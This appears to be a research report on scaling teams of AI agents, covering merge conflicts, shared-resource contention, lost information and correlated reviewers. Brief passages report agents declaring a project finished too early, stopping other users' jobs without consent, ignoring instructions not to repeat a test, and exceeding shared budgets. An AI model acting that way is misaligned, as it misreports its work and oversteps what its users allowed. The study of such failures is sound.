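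Another remedy is to make the copies less alike. Giving GPT-4o randomly generated personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised the diversity of its product ideas from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the students' 0.773. Random Shakespeare sonnets raised it only to 0.686, so the variation apparently has to be relevant to the task. Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled ideas from models by four companies and got 0.763, not significantly different from the students' score. But the most varied single model in the pool scored 0.756, so mixing models added little.

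Models from different companies may also produce similar ideas. When Chen and colleagues gave two models from different developers the same earlier papers, the models' ideas were more similar to each other than to the published idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give nearly the same answer to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that the earlier paper's similarity measure exaggerates the problem. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still counted as highly similar because they answered the same question. Some excess similarity remained after they accounted for this. In their own test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80% compared it to a river.

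Mixing models can still help when they tend to approach tasks differently. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), seven agents trained small machine learning models, and most committed to one type of design per task. On a text-prediction task, the three agents built on Kimi and Qwen models chose a recent design, while the other four kept an older one and tuned it more carefully. A mixed team would have tried both. The two groups also used different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. If a developer has one model well ahead of the rest, mixing gives part of the research to weaker models, and varying the instructions given to copies of the best model is likely to sacrifice less quality.

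## Conflicting edits and contention for shared resources

Agents working on different tasks can still interfere with one another. A textual conflict occurs when two branches change the same lines differently, or when one branch deletes a file that the other edits. A design conflict occurs when two changes merge without a textual conflict but rest on different assumptions, so the combined program breaks or does the wrong thing. Contention occurs when several agents need the same file, lock or machine at once and have to queue for it. The σ term of the Universal Scalability Law represents this queuing.

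### How two branches come to conflict

Suppose two of the ten agents with the training script copy it at ten o'clock, when its batch size, the number of examples processed per training step, is 64. One agent raises the batch size to 128, finds that this saves time, and merges its branch at noon. The other lowers it to 32 and tries to merge half an hour after the first. Git, the version-control software most programmers use, compares both branches with the ten o'clock version. It would keep the change if only one agent had edited the line, but because both did, it reports a conflict. The second agent has to work out why the first wanted 128, choose a value, and probably rerun the hour-long training.

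Now suppose the second agent left the batch size alone and edited a different file so that the learning rate peaks after 1,000 steps, which was 64,000 examples in its own tests. The branches merge cleanly, but with the new batch size the peak comes after 128,000 examples, which neither agent has tried. Git cannot detect this because it compares lines of text. A compiler catches some design conflicts, such as when one branch adds a required input to a function and the other calls the function without it, but the team would notice this one only by training the combined version.

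These checks also cause contention. If ten branches merge one at a time and the team trains the model for an hour after each merge, the checks take ten hours, no matter how many agents are waiting. Merging all ten and training once takes an hour, but if the result is bad, someone has to find which change or combination of changes caused the problem.

### How often agents' changes clash

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in 2,807 public repositories. For 79% of them, another agent's pull request was open in the same repository at the same time. The researchers took one pair of these concurrent pull requests from each of 747 repositories and could replay the merge for 716. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as two from OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs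 from different products. In about 42% of the conflicts, one agent had deleted a file that the other edited, or both had created the same file with different contents.

If a fifth of all pairs conflict, ten open branches will have about nine conflicts among their 45 pairs, and a thousand branches will have about 100,000. The κ term of the Universal Scalability Law describes this pairwise growth. A team of a thousand agents would probably have fewer conflicts than that, because a project large enough to occupy them would have more files to spread them over. But if the team grows and the code doesn't, conflicts could grow roughly in proportion to the number of pairs.

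Smaller changes conflict less often. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into the main version of their projects, and 27.67% conflicted. That rate probably overstates the problem, because the sample left out every pull request that had already merged. Only 9.9% of changes of about two lines conflicted, compared with nearly 30% of changes of about 25 lines. Agents can therefore reduce conflicts by merging small changes often, as long as the merging process can keep up.

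### Changes that merge but do not work together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks chosen so that conflicts were likely. In each of 652 tasks, two agents each had to add a feature to the same open-source library. They worked in separate environments but could message each other. The researchers then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but the researchers' reference solutions conflicted in 77% of the tasks, so the agents had to agree on who would change what. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

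GPT-5 succeeded on 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 307 alone and 168 as a pair. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may cooperate better. The comparison also doesn't measure time, and a pair that splits the work may finish sooner even if it fails more often.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may have occurred because more features had to succeed. If each additional agent brought another feature, and features succeeded independently at the rate the two-agent result implies, success would still have dropped to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The remaining drops of 10 and 17 percentage points would be due to the difficulty of coordinating more agents.

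Khatua and colleagues found that letting agents message each other reduced conflicting edits but did not otherwise help them succeed. With ordinary merging, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. When software resolved simple conflicts, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, mostly to prevent conflicts that a program could fix. In one failed task, they agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. In the 50 failures the researchers read closely, the most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner were not following it.

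Software can also prevent textual conflicts entirely. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents wrote in one shared document. A data structure merged simultaneous edits in the same order for every agent, so all copies of the document ended up identical. An agent claimed a part of the program by writing its name next to it, then checked 50 milliseconds later that no other name had replaced it.

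Pugachev ran six small web programming tasks 50 times each in parallel and 50 times each in sequence, and no merge failed. But a preliminary inspection of 60 runs found design conflicts, such as two definitions of the same thing, in about 5% to 10% of them. Working in parallel was 1.27 times as fast as working in sequence on a tic-tac-toe game with largely independent parts, but only 0.72 times as fast on an algorithm-animation program, whose parts have to stay in sync.

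The parallel agents also wrote 189% more code for the animation program, which Pugachev considers the main cause of the slowdown. Per character of code, they were faster on five of the six tasks, but that measure overstates their speed if the extra code was unnecessary. A language model that graded the programs scored the parallel versions higher on efficiency but lower on code quality, so at least some of the extra code may have been useful.

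### Cursor's locks, planners and workers

Cursor's first designs for large teams of coding agents ran into severe contention, even though the company sells coding agents and has a commercial interest in showing that such teams work. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes agents of equal rank that coordinated through a shared file. Each agent was supposed to lock the file, read what the others were doing, claim a task and unlock the file. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and others edited the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three would have.

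Under Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 2.5 from twenty agents implies that 37% of the work is serial, which limits the speed-up to 2.7 however many agents are used. Adding agents to this design would have lengthened the queue with little gain in speed.

Cursor replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, which avoids waiting when clashes are rare. Agents could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. The agent then had to read the file again before retrying. This made the system more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. With no agent responsible for the hard problems, they worked for long periods without progress.

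The next designs separated planning from execution. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes an early version in which a lead agent handed out tasks and the slowest worker held up the others. In a later version, the lead also planned, reviewed and merged the work, and became so overloaded that it slept at random and declared the project finished too early. Cursor settled on planners that write tasks and appoint sub-planners for parts of the project. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository, without talking to other workers, and sends a report to the planner. With this design, agents wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week and made up to 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour.

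Quality control had also created a queue at Cursor, where hundreds of workers had to submit their changes to an integrator, an agent that checked all work before it entered the main version. Requiring every commit to be free of errors caused delays too, because a single typing mistake could stop the whole team. Many agents would rush to fix it and interfere with one another's changes, much as Carlini's sixteen agents did with the Linux kernel. Lin removed the integrator and accepted a small, steady rate of errors, with a final clean-up before release. That works for code whose errors show up when it compiles or runs, but an error in an experimental result may never be detected.

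Hardware was another bottleneck, since each team ran on one large computer. When hundreds of agents compiled the browser at the same time, they read and wrote many gigabytes a second and had to wait for the disk. In a later run, the browser was divided into many self-contained packages, compiling took far less time, and throughput was several times higher. Giving each agent its own machine would also solve the problem, and the 1,000 agents on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had separate sandboxes.

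### Rebuilding SQLite under two harnesses

In July 2026, Cursor compared its old harness with a redesigned one by having agents under each write SQLite, a database program, in Rust (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded their databases on millions of test queries that the agents did not know about. At the four-hour cutoff, the new harness scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%.

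The detailed figures come from three combinations of models. In one, Grok 4.5, which Lin calls Cursor's own model, did all the work. In the other two, a stronger model planned and Composer 2.5 carried out the tasks.

| Models | Measure | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 throughout | Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Grok 4.5 throughout | Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
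| Grok 4.5 throughout | Packages | 54 | 9 |
| Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | Lines of engine code | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | Lines of engine code | 19,013 | 4,645 |

The gap in conflicts is even wider per hour than in total, because Cursor paused the old Grok run before the end of its second hour, while the new one ran for four hours. But the old run also made 68,000 commits, at about 70 times the new run's pace, and had roughly one conflict per commit. If the new run kept a steady pace, it made about 2,000 commits and had at most one conflict for every two commits. Most of the reduction therefore came from making far fewer commits. Since the new run produced a much better database, Lin is probably right that most of the old commits were wasted activity.

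With Fable 5 as planner, both harnesses eventually passed every test, so the old one's additional 54,000 lines gave it no advantage in the final test results. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the old harness reached 97% and the new one 100%.

Lin describes several failures behind these figures, and a fix for each. The old Grok run's 54 packages included three for SQL, the database query language, because planners that were unaware of each other had built the same component in different ways. Cursor now tells planners to make design decisions themselves and never to leave the same decision to two groups. Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. They now record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision references the document. If two documents conflict, a separate agent reconciles them, and the references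 show which code has to change.

When two workers' edits collided, each worker tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon its own. Cursor had earlier concluded that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but it now has a neutral agent resolve them. This should cause less of a queue than the old integrator did, because the neutral agent handles only changes that clash. Some collisions came from files that grew enormous as many agents each added a little. Workers can now flag such a file, which blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller ones.

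Agents were also reluctant to make necessary changes to core code. Cursor now allows an agent to break core code deliberately and leave a comment explaining why. Everything that relies on the old design then fails to compile, which exposes a design conflict that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The agents responsible for those parts read the comment and update their code. To stop the remaining errors from accumulating, Cursor added several kinds of reviewer, some of which see a worker's full record and others only the code.

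Cursor made these changes together and also replaced Git with its own version-control software, so we cannot tell from the comparison which fix mattered most. We also cannot calculate a speed-up over a lone agent, because Cursor graded its lone-agent runs only informally. But the models and time limits were the same under both harnesses, so the difference came from how the agents were organised. An estimate of λ from teams using one harness may therefore be badly wrong for the same models using another.

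### Avoiding conflicts by working apart

The model makes a large difference too. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a virtual machine for each agent and a shared forum and repository. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged very few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Teams using newer models merged most of their pull requests.

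Anthropic told its agents to take particular roles, or to obey one of them as chief executive, but this made little difference. Cursor had much more success with roles, possibly because its harness enforced them, while Anthropic only described them in the prompt.

Anthropic also measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. A score of zero means an agent never touched a file another agent had worked on. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly sharing files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high degree of sharing.

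Anthropic considers this separation a failure to work together. It could also be good practice, since human programmers often assign files to owners to avoid conflicts, and Cursor's improved harness tries to keep agents apart. The sharing score can't distinguish a well-divided project from one whose parts don't fit together. The quality of the games doesn't show which interpretation is right either, because they were bad with every model, with baffling interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for human players.

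### Shared queues and budgets

Agents that never edit the same file can still compete for machines or money. In another experiment, Anthropic's agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs accepted. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. An agent may gain by sending requests more often than the others, but similar copies are likely to do the same, which removes the advantage.

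Telling agents how much of a shared resource they have used only partly prevents overuse. *Global Coherence* (2026) reports that teams of GPT-6 Sol agents with a joint limit of 20 tool calls made between 57 and 72. Showing them a running count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four out of five teams still exceeded the limit. Giving each role its own quota was enough to keep teams within it. Quotas work less well when nobody knows in advance which agent will have the most valuable use for the resource.

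Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied that harder problem with agents that served different users. Between 4 and 16 simulated researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs, and all the agents shared one overnight token budget that was too small to complete every job. These users described how important their jobs were but did not rank them against anyone else's. Across 25 scenarios, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message one another and 7% when they could not, while a single Opus 5 agent that served every user achieved 64%. The corresponding figures for Sonnet 5 were 12%, 2% and 32%.

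Many agents in the larger teams took no action on the jobs. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 82% to 25%. The scenarios differed with team size, which may explain part of the fall. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because an agent was at least setting priorities.

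Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users outperformed the single agent, but teams with sixteen did not. A shared ranking may matter more than the lead itself. In a related test, four agents had to merge their users' changes before a deadline with only one or two machines for testing. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the possible value, compared with 92% for a single agent. Once the agents knew the priority order and which change to drop, they reached about 97%, and Opus 5 did about as well without a lead.

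The other two settings had different bottlenecks. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. In the other setting, agents placing group orders or bookings often committed before reading messages that teammates had already sent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts without any change, 45.5% succeeded, compared with 73.1% when the software blocked agents from committing until they had read their messages. Like Cursor's rejected writes, this block prevented agents from acting on outdated information.

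Research copies on the same team would normally share one goal, so these results probably overstate how badly they would divide a budget. The results apply more directly to a laboratory where each researcher has a separate set of agents and all the agents submit experiments to the same chips.

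## Information lost between agents

A team of agents can do worse than a single agent even when it divides the work cleanly and has no merge conflicts, because much of what one agent learns may never reach another's context.

### Four ways to lose a finding

In the training script example, one agent found that larger batches cause trouble only in the first five minutes. If another agent had just found a way to stabilise the start of training, combining the two findings would save several minutes.

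The first agent may never report its experiment because the run failed, or it may leave the five minutes out of its summary. Even if the full report arrives, the second agent, with forty other reports in its context, may not connect this one with its own work. Or it may see the connection but drop the idea because the other eight agents all favour small batches.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show that a perfectly accurate summary can lose all the information another agent needs. In their example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. Exchanging these estimates doesn't help them determine whether the connectors match, but exchanging the connector types does. Research agents risk the same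 loss when they report how promising an idea looks without the measurements behind that judgement.

### The cost of telling everyone

Agents could avoid selecting and summarising by sending everything to everyone. N agents form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45 channels, a team of 100 has 4,950 and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. If every agent sends each of the others a 500-token report every round, an agent in a team of ten reads 4,500 tokens a round. In a team of 1,000, each agent would read almost 500,000 tokens, more than twice what fits in the context of Anthropic's research system, and the whole team would read about half a billion. People often hold long meetings before they start work, but Anthropic points out that agents use about as many resources passing on context as acting on it.

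A long context can also make an agent less reliable. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a trade-off between giving an agent the full history, which lengthens its context, and giving it a summary, which may omit something it needs. A summary is better only when the shorter context prevents more mistakes than the missing information causes.

An agent can save a lot of reading by asking for the information it needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another agent the number of the entry it needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked for its entry, but only 74 when the first had to choose entries to send without knowing which one was needed. A more compact code let the whole table fit in the message and removed the difference. A table of 1,024 entries also fit, in a message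 of 256 tokens, but the model got 3 of 25 questions wrong until the researchers allowed it eight times as much reasoning. Compression had moved some of the work from sending the message to reading it.

Agents also do not all need to hear from one another. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, had 40 agents work out which 4 of 16 possible forces governed a simulated object. When one agent rules out a force, every agent that hears of it can discard all hypotheses containing that force. The paper derives a formula for how many other agents each agent must be in contact with for wrong hypotheses to disappear faster than new ones arise. For this task, the formula gives five or six of the other 39.

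Simple rule-based agents behaved much as the formula predicts, but language-model agents often did not, partly because some failed to communicate with their neighbours. An agent that doesn't report a failed test deprives the others of important information, because the most useful message in this kind of search is usually that something has been ruled out.

### Data spread over many agents

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, measured what happens when no agent has all the data. They divided the input for 30 computing tasks evenly among 2 to 100 agents. The tasks have three levels:

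- Level I tasks, such as finding the largest number, require each agent to send one partial result to a collector.
- Level II tasks, such as computing a running total, require exchanges mainly between neighbours.
- Level III tasks, such as sorting all the numbers, may require any agent to have data from any other.

For comparison, a single agent received the complete input. The relative coordination cost is 1 minus the ratio of the team's success rate to the single agent's. If the single agent succeeds 80% of the time and the team 41%, it is 1 − 41/80, or about 49%.

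The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell shows the single agent's success rate, then the team's, then the relative coordination cost.

| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7%, 82.0%: cost 15% | 90.0%, 62.0%: cost 31% | 80.0%, 41.0%: cost 49% |
| 10 | 76.7%, 51.3%: cost 33% | 73.3%, 22.0%: cost 70% | 60.0%, 9.0%: cost 85% |
| 50 | 33.3%, 18.0%: cost 46% | 30.0%, 6.0%: cost 80% | 26.7%, 0%: cost 100% |
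| 100 | 20.0%, 10.0%: cost 50% | 13.3%, 5.0%: cost 62% | 10.0%, 0%: cost 100% |

Even a team of two agents loses 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and a team of fifty loses 80% to 100% of it on the two harder levels. The largest percentages make the loss look worse than it is, because the amount of data grows with the team and the single agent also gets worse. The 100% loss at fifty agents is a fall from 27% to zero. The study also required every agent to submit the complete answer, whereas a research team needs only one correct copy. All three models tested are open-weight, and two of them did much worse than the best, DeepSeek-V3.1.

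Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents gather facts but fail to combine them, though in the runs whose logs they classified, failing to gather enough was at least as common. On Level I tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 teams had an average score of 88% for partly correct answers but a success rate of only 62%. In 28.6% of the classified runs, agents had received all the data and still computed the wrong answer. In 37.2%, agents submitted too early, in one case after hearing from 28 of 100 agents, and in 29.9% they could not agree on an answer. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

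Large teams may have gathered too little information because each agent sent too few messages. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent about 11 to 14 messages each in teams of every size from 10 to 100. That is enough to reach every colleague in a team of ten, but only about one in seven in a team of a hundred. On a simple task, the agents chose one agent to collect the data without being told to, and this worked well. On Level III tasks, such a leader made results worse because it received more data than it could process, much as Cursor's lead agent was overloaded.

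### Two halves of a small problem

Information also gets lost when only two agents work on a small problem. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can generally solve alone. They gave each of two copies of the same model half the information and let them talk for up to 50 exchanges. The collaboration tax is the single agent's score minus the pair's.

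Across 11 models, pairs of agents scored an average of 28% lower than a single agent. The loss was 44% on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% on questions about relationships such as family trees, and 15% on constraint problems such as scheduling. The weakest models lost about half their score, and the loss shrank as models became more capable. On constraint problems, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscored the same model working alone. These figures cover only accuracy, since the study did not time the pairs.

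Sun and colleagues also gave a single agent both halves without merging them, and it kept 93% to 99% of its original score. The models could therefore combine the two halves, at least for puzzles this small, but two agents working together often failed to do so.

In the failed conversations, agents commonly stated facts that were in neither agent's half of the information, did not ask for what they lacked, did not write out the combined information, or accepted an answer without recalculating it. In one run, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and reported walls that did not exist. Its partner never questioned them, and the pair planned its route around them. In a logic puzzle, two agents took turns announcing clues, never asked each other a question, and filled in one of twelve cells correctly.

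Instructions aimed at all four faults recovered about 38% of the loss. Agents had to cite a source for each claim, ask a specific question early, list the combined facts before answering, and redo their partner's calculation. The conversations took fewer turns but contained 43% more text, so some of the pairs' accuracy required additional coordination overhead.

### Facts against a consensus

In the puzzles, each agent knew that its partner had the other half. Researchers usually don't know which of their colleagues has seen something important. Psychologists have studied this situation since 1985 using what they call hidden profiles, according to *Consilience* (2026). In a hidden profile, the facts everyone in the group knows favour a wrong choice, and the facts only individual members know reveal the right one when someone combines them.

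*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, and that the two alternatives, East Town and West City, are well prepared. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam is about to release water, a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fire has stopped the truck. Only the four facts together show that North Hill is the right choice.

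In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a decision with two options, such as whom to hire, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, but after discussion most of these groups chose the option that the shared facts wrongly favoured.

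Information can be lost when agents never mention their private facts, or when they mention them but defer to the group once it has formed a view. Li and colleagues found that unmentioned facts were the main problem in their tasks. When they put everything each agent knew into its first message, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 4% to 93%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17% to 98%. A lighter procedure, in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, raised accuracy to 80% and 73%, respectively.

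Four agents with a few facts each can easily tell one another everything they know, but agents that have run experiments for a week cannot. Larger groups also did worse. After discussion, GPT-4.1 groups of three were right 51% of the time and groups of seven were right 2% of the time, though the larger groups had different tasks.

Information can also be lost when agents give way to the group. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents private opinions that opposed a group norm and found average conformity of 64% to 94%, depending on the model. However, the instructions asked agents to balance honesty with social awareness, and agents discussing an experiment might speak more freely. Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter might reduce conformity, but it would also help false reports spread.

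Better models may solve much of this. Anthropic found that more intelligent Claude models got better results, and the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is large. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor how well it reasoned on its own reliably predicted how well its groups did, but they tested older models. Models also don't need to do very well to match people. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, human groups were right 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts from the start.

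### Findings nobody understands yet

Unlike the facts in a hidden profile, much of what researchers learn does not make sense by itself, because an odd result may become meaningful only when someone compares it with later ones. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied such findings with 56 small interactive worlds whose rules the agents had to discover, such as the order in which to operate a machine's controls. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next.

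All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The notes failed to preserve between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history. With GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had in its fourth round.

Most of the loss for the strongest models came from basing each note on the previous one. A writer leaves out an observation whose importance it has not yet seen, and later agents then cannot compare it with their own observations. When the writer could also read the record of all earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, in the ten worlds where each model had lost most. Asking the writer to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open made little difference. The length of the notes was not the main cause, since the designer of each world could state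 all its rules in 300 characters, and agents that received this statement almost always succeeded. Changing agents did not matter, since a new agent with the complete record did as well as one that had played every round.

GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds that the single agent solved within two rounds. It lost the most in worlds that took five or more rounds or were never solved. Research problems resemble the second group, and a stronger model would probably be given harder problems. The agents in this experiment worked one after another, but a hierarchy in which workers report to sub-planners, who report to a planner, also builds summaries from summaries and could lose half-understood findings in the same way. Yibo Liu recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. That suits a small team, but a planner with hundreds of workers below it could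 not read all their records.

### Failed experiments and shared records

People rarely get credit for reporting failures, so knowledge of what doesn't work tends to stay unwritten within a laboratory. Agents don't need credit. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) assigned an agent to turn each failed attempt into a short record. Before every new experiment, a research agent had to accept or reject each record and give a reason. On three new problems about interacting waves, agents without records solved none, agents with records of successes solved one, and agents with records of failures solved all three. On a different set of equations, the failure records helped agents solve two of four problems instead of none. The samples are tiny, but the comparison suggests that failures can be more useful to pass on than successes.

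Recording a failed experiment does not always stop agents from repeating it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tuned a model for organising books at Amazon. Its instructions stated that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) made the model fit its training examples too closely, and that the agent should not test this again. Across several runs, agents still tested it at least six times. They tended to justify such repeats by arguing that the context was different.

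Wang's requirement to respond to every record might have prevented this, but it takes more work as records accumulate. His agents had 58 records to consider. A thousand agents that each recorded one failure an hour would produce 24,000 records a day.

Repeating a failed experiment is sometimes sensible because the context is different, but an agent can judge this only if the record contains enough detail. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) proposes that each record separate the observed result from its interpretation, and include the conditions tested, the remaining uncertainty and links to the evidence. For the training script, such a record would contain the batch size and learning rate, the fact that training was unstable only in the first five minutes, and a note that the cause is unknown. The agent that had found a way to stabilise the start would then have a reason to try larger batches again.

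Putting everything into shared storage does not ensure that agents use it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 teams succeeded 31.5% of the time with shared files and 40.4% when they broadcast messages. For the other two models, shared files ranked second of three methods. *Learning to Share* (2026) reports that parallel teams finished sooner with a shared memory when a trained controller chose what to store, but sharing everything brought no similar gain. A shared database is easier to rely on in a formal proof project, where software can check each entry, than in experimental research, where a result may hold only under the conditions of one test.

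The benefits of communication can still far outweigh the information lost. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) compared teams of communicating agents with the best result from agents working independently. In a game, three communicating agents succeeded as often as the best of 13 independent ones, and five succeeded as often as the best of 33. According to the paper, the benefit may be smaller when agents cannot check their progress as they work.

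These results differ partly because the comparisons use different baselines. Silo-Bench, the collaboration tax and the hidden-profile tests compare a team with one agent that has all the information. In a long research project with many experiments, there may be no such agent, because the full record would not fit into its context or would be too long for it to use reliably. The practical alternative to a team is then a set of agents that share nothing, and a team can do much better than that even if much of what its members learn never reaches the others.

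## Errors that spread from one agent to others

The findings that do reach other agents may be wrong. A cascading error is a mistake by one agent that another agent adopts as a premise, like the ten-minute saving measured on the wrong data in the training script example. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion would fail without it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count.

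An independent error, such as a misread log, stays with the agent that made it, and a teammate who repeats the work will probably notice it. A shared error occurs when several copies make the same mistake because they have the same weights, not because one told the others. For example, if the instructions don't make clear which data to test on, all the copies may pick the wrong set. Cutting communication would stop a cascading error, which passes from one agent to another, but not a shared one.

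### A hundred pieces that must all be right

Suppose a project consists of 100 pieces, each 99% likely to be correct, and fails if any piece is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that every piece is correct is 0.99^100, or 37%. If a check lets the agents find and fix nine in ten errors, the error rate per piece falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or 90%.

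A larger team will usually take on a larger project. If a project has 1,000 pieces, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000 without a check and 37% with one. A second check that catches nine in ten of the remaining errors raises it to 90%. Each tenfold increase in the size of the project requires only one more check to keep the same chance of success, as long as each new check catches nine in ten of the errors that earlier ones missed.

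Reviews by language models can catch far fewer than nine errors in ten. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested such reviews on 30 pieces of code and documentation containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. At that rate, the project with 100 pieces would succeed 56% of the time. One review by the same model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%, which would raise the project's success rate to 65%. This combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one.

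### Checkers with the same blind spots

Now suppose the checker is a copy of the worker. Half of the worker's errors are ones the checker would also make, so it never catches them, but it still catches nine in ten of the others. The error rate per piece falls only to 0.55%, and the project succeeds 58% of the time instead of 90%. Further checks by the same model cannot raise the success rate above 61%.

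Even partial blind spots can make repeated checks much less effective. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses a system that returns an answer only if every check accepts it. The errors that pass the early checks are those the checker is most likely to accept, so each further check removes a smaller share of what remains. In one example, half of the answers are wrong and a single check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, ten of them would make the accepted answers 99.9994% reliable. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, reliability is 98.2%, so errors are about 3,000 times as common. Checks also reject some correct answers, and Han shows that under some conditions adding more checks eventually makes the accepted answers less reliable.

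The overlap between two models' errors can be calculated directly. If they wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the fraction that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of the false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are uncorrelated, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, so the second model catches 95% of the first one's errors. If the correlation is 0.36, both accept 2.9% of the false claims, and the second model catches only 71% of the first one's errors.

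*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family when they judged claims from the models' internal activations. For models from different families it was 0.26, which would raise the catch rate in the example to 78%. But the measured benefit was very small. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs, and a second way of reading the activations reversed the order. Error rates varied so much between models that choosing a more accurate checker would usually help more than choosing a more distantly related one.

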